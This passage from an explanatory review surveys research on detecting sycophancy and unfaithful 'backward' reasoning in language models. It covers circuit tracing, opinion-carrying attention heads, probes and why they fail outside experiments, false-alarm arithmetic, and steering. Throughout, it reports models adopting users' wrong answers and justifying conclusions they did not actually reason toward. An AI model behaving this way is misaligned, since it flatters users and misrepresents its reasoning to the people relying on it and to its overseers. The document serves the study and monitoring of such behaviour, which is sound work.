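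They also call the example somewhat artificial, and they had a clear guess about what they would find before they examined it. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. They don't claim that the same mechanism operates elsewhere. Because the method misses so much, failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

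Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, says that understanding a circuit takes a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Modern models can write thousands of words of reasoning.

### How an opinion reaches the answer

Other researchers have looked for where a user's opinion enters the model's computation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions preceded by a statement such as "I believe the right answer is B". The stated answer was always wrong, and the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, though they would have chosen some of those wrong answers without the opinion.

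The researchers then examined Llama 3.1 8B layer by layer, using a method that shows which answer the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. Up to about layer 10, it favoured neither the correct answer nor the user's. Around layers 16 to 19, it began to favour the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer when it did.

Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer when the opinion was present. This differs slightly from their description of the opinion overriding what the model had learned, because there was little to override.

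They tested causation by swapping activations between runs with and without the user's opinion. Inserting activations from a run without the opinion into a run with it cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement with the user to 47%. But they made the swap at layer 32, the last in this model. Activations there are already close to the final output, so the test gives little evidence about where the opinion first took effect.

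Claims of expertise changed each model's rate of agreement by only 4.4 percentage points at most. This is hard to reconcile with weighing opinions as evidence, since an expert's view should count for more. Models also agreed more with a user's own opinion than with the same opinion attributed to someone else. Shapira and colleagues found that credible sources had much more influence than the user did, but they tested larger and more recent models.

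### Heads that carry the opinion

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, separated the user's opinion from the process of finding an answer. They used factual questions that a model answered correctly until a user suggested a wrong option. Suppose the correct answer is D and the user says B. For the control prompt, the researchers leave out the opinion and swap the labels so that the correct answer becomes B. Both prompts change the model's answer from D to B.

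They then copied activations from the original run into each changed run, one layer at a time, and measured how far this restored the original answer:

recovery = (Δ patched − Δ changed) / (Δ original − Δ changed)

Δ is the model's score for D minus its score for B. If Δ is 4 in the original run, −2 in the changed run and 1 after patching, the recovery is 0.5, because patching moved Δ halfway back to its original value.

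In Llama 3.1 8B, patching began to undo the user's influence around layer 12. In the control prompt, patching had almost no effect until layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve an answer. The user's opinion was therefore already present when retrieval began, and it biased what the model retrieved. This sequence occurs while the model computes a single token, not over the course of a chain of thought.

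The researchers traced the opinion to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Disabling a few of them removed most of Llama's sycophancy with little loss of accuracy on questions that included no opinion. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

Mostly the same heads mattered when the user disagreed in a later message, and when the user described the answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. But when the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten most important heads were the same. Some of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer. A detector built around one kind of pressure could therefore miss the other.

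This fills part of the gap left by the cosine case by identifying components that bring the user's view into the computation, but it doesn't explain why training produced them. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the same heads carry a textbook's claim or a stranger's opinion, so the heads may carry any suggested answer rather than serve specifically to please users. That would fit Shapira and colleagues' finding that deference and useful updating share some weights.

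Attention patterns alone don't show which heads cause sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that heads linked to sycophancy in Gemma 3 attend mostly to the user's disagreement and the model's apologetic phrases, and that steering those heads reduces sycophantic replies. But in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), removing the head whose attention shifted most in response to sycophantic prompts barely changed the output.

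### Beyond the cosine problem

No published study appears to have repeated the cosine finding in ordinary conversation or traced the same backward step in a newer model. Barez and colleagues still used the finding in late 2026 as an example of a model working backward from a hint. Wang and colleagues asked models to answer without any written reasoning, as did Chen and colleagues, who also excluded subjects that mainly require multi-step calculation.

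*Answer Thrashing*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for the newer model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a related problem in which the model sometimes keeps writing an answer other than the one it has worked out. In one case it repeatedly wrote 81.0 milliwatts after concluding that the answer was 405 or 810. The model's output conflicted with its reasoning, but no user had suggested the wrong number.

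Lindsey and colleagues suggested looking for signs of unfaithful reasoning that hold across many prompts, so that software could recognize them. Some later work builds graphs on a larger scale. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one for each step of a chain of thought, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds one for each sentence, using selected tokens.

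The four-day-week study would be harder to trace than the cosine example. A researcher could trace the word "adequate" in the supporter's reply and look for a path from "I support a four-day week". But the model might have committed to a favourable remark several words earlier, and the graph for "adequate" would then mostly show how it finished the sentence. It would be harder still to trace why the model didn't mention the missing control group, because these graphs only explain tokens that the model wrote.

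## How far can a detector be trusted outside the experiment?

Tracing a circuit by hand takes hours, so checking many replies for backward reasoning requires a faster detector, such as a probe or another AI that reads the text. These detectors tend to look better in experiments than they would be in everyday use, because researchers choose the kind of pressure, know which replies it changed, and often test on collections where biased replies are common. In ordinary conversations, nobody knows what kind of pressure is present or which replies it changed, and biased replies may be rare.

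### A decision or just the next word?

A probe might predict, one word in advance, that a model will call the four-day-week sample adequate. This would not show that the model reached that verdict long before, though it may have. The model's activations at that point must contain whatever it needs to write the next word, so the probe could succeed even if the model was only considering the idea.

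In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon separated these possibilities by training two probes of the same kind on the same activations, one to identify the candidate answer the model would name next and the other to identify its final answer. They recorded the activations during a made-up reasoning task with several candidates, just before the model first named a wrong one. In every case, the model had not yet named the right answer but later chose it.

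| Model | Next candidate identified (chance) | Final answer identified (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

Chance is higher for the next candidate because it is never the right answer here, which leaves one fewer to guess among.

In Qwen, the final answer became detectable only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the model first stated the answer in its conclusion, the probe identified it 18% of the time. This rate rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell to 39% two tokens afterwards.

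The researchers also checked that the probe could have found a final answer if one had been there. They added an artificial signal for the right answer to Qwen's activations, and even at a tenth of full strength it raised the probe's accuracy to 32%. Any natural signal was therefore either weaker than this artificial one or in a form the probe couldn't detect.

A second experiment gave the opposite result. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B, with its thinking mode on, on general-knowledge questions, using a probe that combined information from all the tokens so far. The probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points when identifying the final answer, but by only 23 when identifying the next option. Before the model had mentioned any option, the probe already beat its baseline by 40 points for the final answer. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe identified the model's answer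 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was detecting the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

It isn't clear why the results differ, because the model, the task, the probe and the positions all changed between the two experiments. The researchers tried to vary the model and the task separately, but on the made-up task the probes for the next candidate didn't train reliably. They also point out that the strong result for Qwen3 8B doesn't establish when the model committed to an answer.

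This problem affects some earlier findings more than others. Cox and colleagues applied their probes before any reasoning, when a model isn't usually about to name an answer. The problem is much more likely to affect a probe applied in the middle of a reply that weighs up both sides, as a reply about the four-day-week study probably would.

### Training on the wrong examples

A probe learns from labelled examples, and human labels are scarce. Angdembay and colleagues could record activations from two of their models, and people had labelled only 221 chains of thought from those two as unfaithful. An easy way to get more examples is to give a model the answer and tell it to write a justification.

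The researchers did this with seven open models on mathematics problems, and compared the justifications with chains in which the same model had solved the problem itself. The probes could tell the two kinds apart in all seven models, even though both kinds ended in the correct answer and the probes never saw the instruction. But they didn't work on the chains that people had labelled. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC averaged 0.43 across layers on chains with wrong answers and 0.56 on chains with correct ones, neither reliably better than guessing.

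They also built a set of examples by taking problems that a model had got wrong, having the user suggest the correct answer, and keeping the replies that switched to it without mentioning the suggestion. Llama produced 185 of these. Probes trained on these examples did carry over to some of the human-labelled chains. On chains with wrong answers, their AUC averaged 0.62 across layers and was 0.69 at the best layer.

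Problem difficulty doesn't seem to explain this. The hinted problems were ones the model had failed, so a probe given only the question could identify them somewhat better than chance (AUC 0.65). When the researchers applied that probe to the human-labelled chains, it did no better than guessing.

But probes trained on hinted chains transferred inconsistently to human-labelled ones. Llama's probes didn't work reliably on human-labelled chains with correct answers, which is odd because every hinted chain in their training set ended in a correct answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B, probes trained on mathematics didn't transfer at all. When the researchers used logic questions instead, the probes transferred in Qwen but not in Llama. The researchers don't know what the hinted and human-labelled chains have in common.

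The instructed examples may have failed because a model told to justify an answer is openly doing what it was asked. A probe trained on replies to "make the case for this study" might learn to recognize advocacy and miss backward reasoning presented as a neutral assessment.

The form of the user's pressure also matters. Shapira and colleagues trained a probe to recognize sycophantic answers after a user had suggested a wrong option. It was about 99% accurate when they reworded the suggestion, but only about 51% accurate when the user instead pushed back after the model's first answer or gave an argument. The probe still ranked sycophantic answers above others fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.82, but its original cutoff had become almost useless. This usually happens because nearly all the scores now fall on the same side of the cutoff.

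A detector's performance may drop less when the subject changes than when the pressure on the model changes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes separate probes trained to detect sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions. All had an AUC above 0.90 on the type they were trained on, and in Gemma 3 12B, each did almost as well on the other type.

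### Surface cues

A probe can also succeed by picking up patterns visible in the text. Researchers usually check for this by training a simple classifier on the words alone and comparing its accuracy with the probe's. When Duszenko did this for sentences that turn a model toward the user's answer, the probe was 15 percentage points more accurate than the word-based classifier in one model and 9 points less accurate in another.

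Another check is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. Any success it then has comes from the procedure, because the labels no longer match the examples. *Why2Speak*, which studied a model deciding whether to speak up in a group conversation, trained probes to identify which of five kinds of help the conversation needed. Guessing would score 20%, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 29%, so a score of 30% from the real probe would have been little evidence that it had learned anything. The real probe scored 51% before the reasoning began, so the result holds up.

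A probe's results also depend on where it is placed. At the end of the reasoning, the probes in *Why2Speak* agreed more with the kind of help the model had named in its explanation than with the kind the conversation needed. Most of that agreement was absent in probes placed before the reasoning. The later probes may only have been picking up the explanation the model had just written.

The examples without the behaviour should be chosen as carefully as those with it. If every sycophantic reply in a training set agrees with the user and every honest one disagrees, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting agreement. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) used a set in which 29% of the honest replies agree with a user who is right. A probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify those replies. For the four-day-week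 study, the honest examples should include favourable replies that the model would have given to any user.

Developers often have a model judge which of two answers is better, but its choice can change when the answers appear in the opposite order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) used a well-controlled probe to test whether a judge's activations from a single judgment could predict such a change. The study used 534 pairs of answers and four small judges, which changed their verdicts on 31% to 50% of pairs when the order was reversed.

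The probes had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.85, depending on the judge. That was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than the AUC of a classifier the researchers trained on more obvious clues, including the judge's stated confidence, the gap between its scores for the two verdicts, the lengths of the answers and which answer the judge had picked. The advantage grew to between 0.11 and 0.13 when the researchers compared only cases in which the judge had picked the same answer, so the probes weren't just detecting the choice.

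Shaik and colleagues ran 100 pairs twice in the same order, and no verdict changed. Reversing the order changed 19 to 47 verdicts, so random variation can't explain those changes. They also applied the probes without adjustment to a different collection of 1,802 comparisons, where the AUC was 0.69 to 0.85.

A similar probe could be trained to predict, from one reply to a user who supports the four-day week, whether the verdict would change if the user opposed it. The probe would still not show when the model reached its verdict. Shaik and colleagues also do not claim that the judges use the information their probes found, or that their list of obvious clues was complete.

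### False alarms when backward replies are rare

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when the thing it looks for is uncommon. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 replies really were written backward from the user's preferred conclusion. A detector catches 80% of them, and wrongly flags 20% of the others:

0.80 × 50 = 40 correct flags

0.20 × 950 = 190 false alarms

40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 0.17

Only 17% of the flagged replies contained backward reasoning, so an auditor who treated every flag as proof would be wrong about five times out of six.

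This hypothetical detector is better than most real ones. If the scores for backward and other replies follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of backward replies with a 20% false alarm rate corresponds to an AUC of about 0.88. A detector with an AUC of 0.75, which is closer to the published results for hints, would catch only 27 of the 50 backward replies at the same false alarm rate, and about 12% of its flags would be correct.

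The detector is still useful for deciding which replies to examine first. A flagged reply is more than three times as likely to contain backward reasoning as one picked at random, and only 10 of the 770 unflagged replies contain any.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common backward replies are. In the invented stance-swap results, at least 22 of the 72 favourable replies to supporters depended on the supporter's remark. If exactly 22 did, the same detector would flag about 18 of them and 10 of the other 50, so 64% of its flags would be correct. A developer who measured this share on supporters' conversations would badly overestimate it for all conversations.

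A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first but its mistakes were unrelated, using it to check the 230 flagged replies would leave 32 backward replies and 38 others flagged, so 46% of the remaining flags would be correct. Angdembay and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and an AI judge were almost uncorrelated on 144 of Llama's wrong answers, and that combining them worked modestly better than using the judge alone. But this is a small sample from one model, and two detectors that both react to a confident tone, for example, would raise the same false alarms.

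A detector can have these problems and still score high on accuracy. The model in *Why2Speak* should speak up in only about 13% of cases, so a detector that always predicted silence would be right about 87% of the time. In the example of 1,000 replies, a detector that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate.

### Small models and short questions

Most of the evidence on probes comes from models far smaller than the ones people use. Mirtaheri and Belkin, Duszenko, and Shaik and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the first two studies used only multiple-choice questions. Boppana and colleagues studied much larger models, but their prompts did not include a user's opinion. The activations of the leading commercial models are available only to their developers.

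Real conversations are also much longer than exam questions. *Why2Speak* trained a probe on three-line extracts and found that it did little better than chance on whole conversations. New probes trained on whole conversations found a broadly similar pattern, so the conversations did contain the information that the original probe couldn't use.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind met the same problem in a commercial model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, but probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Averaging over a long text can dilute the signal from a few suspicious words, so the researchers designed probes that respond to the highest-scoring tokens instead. This helped, and the work contributed to probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

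So probes can work in a commercial product, but harmful requests are easier to detect than backward reasoning. People can label a harmful request by reading the prompt, but deciding whether a favourable reply was reasoned backward requires knowing what the model would have written for someone else, which a single conversation doesn't show.

### Correcting a reply while the model writes it

Some researchers want to use a detector to change the reply as well as flag it. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MONICA*, built a system that watches for sycophancy during the reasoning and steers the model away from it. A probe gives each recent stretch of reasoning a score from 0 to 1. If the score is high enough, the system sets the strength of the steering to

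α = α(min) + (α(max) − α(min)) × average score

The steering is strongest where the reasoning looks most sycophantic. The researchers scored short stretches of reasoning because sycophantic sentences were hard to detect in a whole chain of thought.

*MONICA* tested its method on three models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 sets of multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. The method came first or second on 33 of 48 measures when compared with four others. On competition mathematics where the user suggested a wrong answer, models using the method answered 44% of the questions correctly, compared with 29% to 37% with the other methods. But they also gave the user's wrong answer 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a majority vote over five attempts.

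Every hint in the test was wrong, so we can't tell from the results whether the system also makes a model ignore users who are right. Other ways of suppressing sycophancy have had that side effect. False alarms would do more harm here than in an audit, because each one would interfere with sound reasoning.

### What to do with only chat access

Someone who can only chat with a model can't tell when it settled on an answer, but they can check whether their opinion changes the answer, starting with a stance-swap test. Any memory of earlier chats should be switched off, because it could reveal the opinion that the neutral prompt leaves out.

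A few replies can reveal only a large effect. If verdicts are about evenly split, 10 replies to each side give a margin of error of roughly 44 percentage points on the gap between them, and 50 replies give about 20 points. Asking separately about the sample size can then show whether the standard changes with the verdict.

If the answers change, the tester can look for the cause by asking explicitly for a neutral assessment, then saying that a coin toss assigned their side, then attributing the opinion to a stranger. The tester reads the AI's reasoning last because it is the least conclusive evidence.

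Somebody who just wants a reliable assessment can skip most of this by leaving their opinion out of the prompt. If they've already mentioned it, they can start a new conversation.

### What to do with access to activations

A researcher who can record activations should still begin with the stance-swap test, on many different studies. Without it, the researcher can't know whether the stance has any effect, how common the effect is, or which replies to use as examples. The clearest examples come from studies that almost never get favourable replies to neutral prompts. If 2 of 100 replies to neutral prompts are favourable and 40 of 100 replies to supporters are, at least 38 of those 40 depended on the supporter's remark. These are extreme cases, so a probe trained on them also needs testing on studies where replies to neutral prompts are divided.

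The next step is to resample the model's replies with the user's opinion kept and with it removed, because this measures what the model does. A probe is worth training only after that, and it should be trained on replies the model wrote in ordinary use rather than justifications it wrote on instruction. The researcher should leave whole topics and at least one form of pressure out of the training set, then test the probe on them. The probe also has to beat a classifier given only the text, a probe trained on shuffled labels, and a probe trained to predict the next verdict the model will mention.

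If the detector passes, the researcher can try steering, with random directions as a control. One failed attempt to steer isn't conclusive. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection, and that the method that produces the best detector doesn't always produce the best steering direction.

The cutoff for flagging a reply should be set last, using conversations like those the detector will monitor, with backward reasoning about as rare as it will be in use. A probe that uses little compute can then select which replies get a check that uses more. Kramár and colleagues did this with cyberattack requests, passing only the uncertain cases (about 8%) to a language model, and the combination appeared to make fewer errors than either alone. For backward reasoning, the second check would be to rerun the flagged prompt several times with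 the user's opinion reversed.
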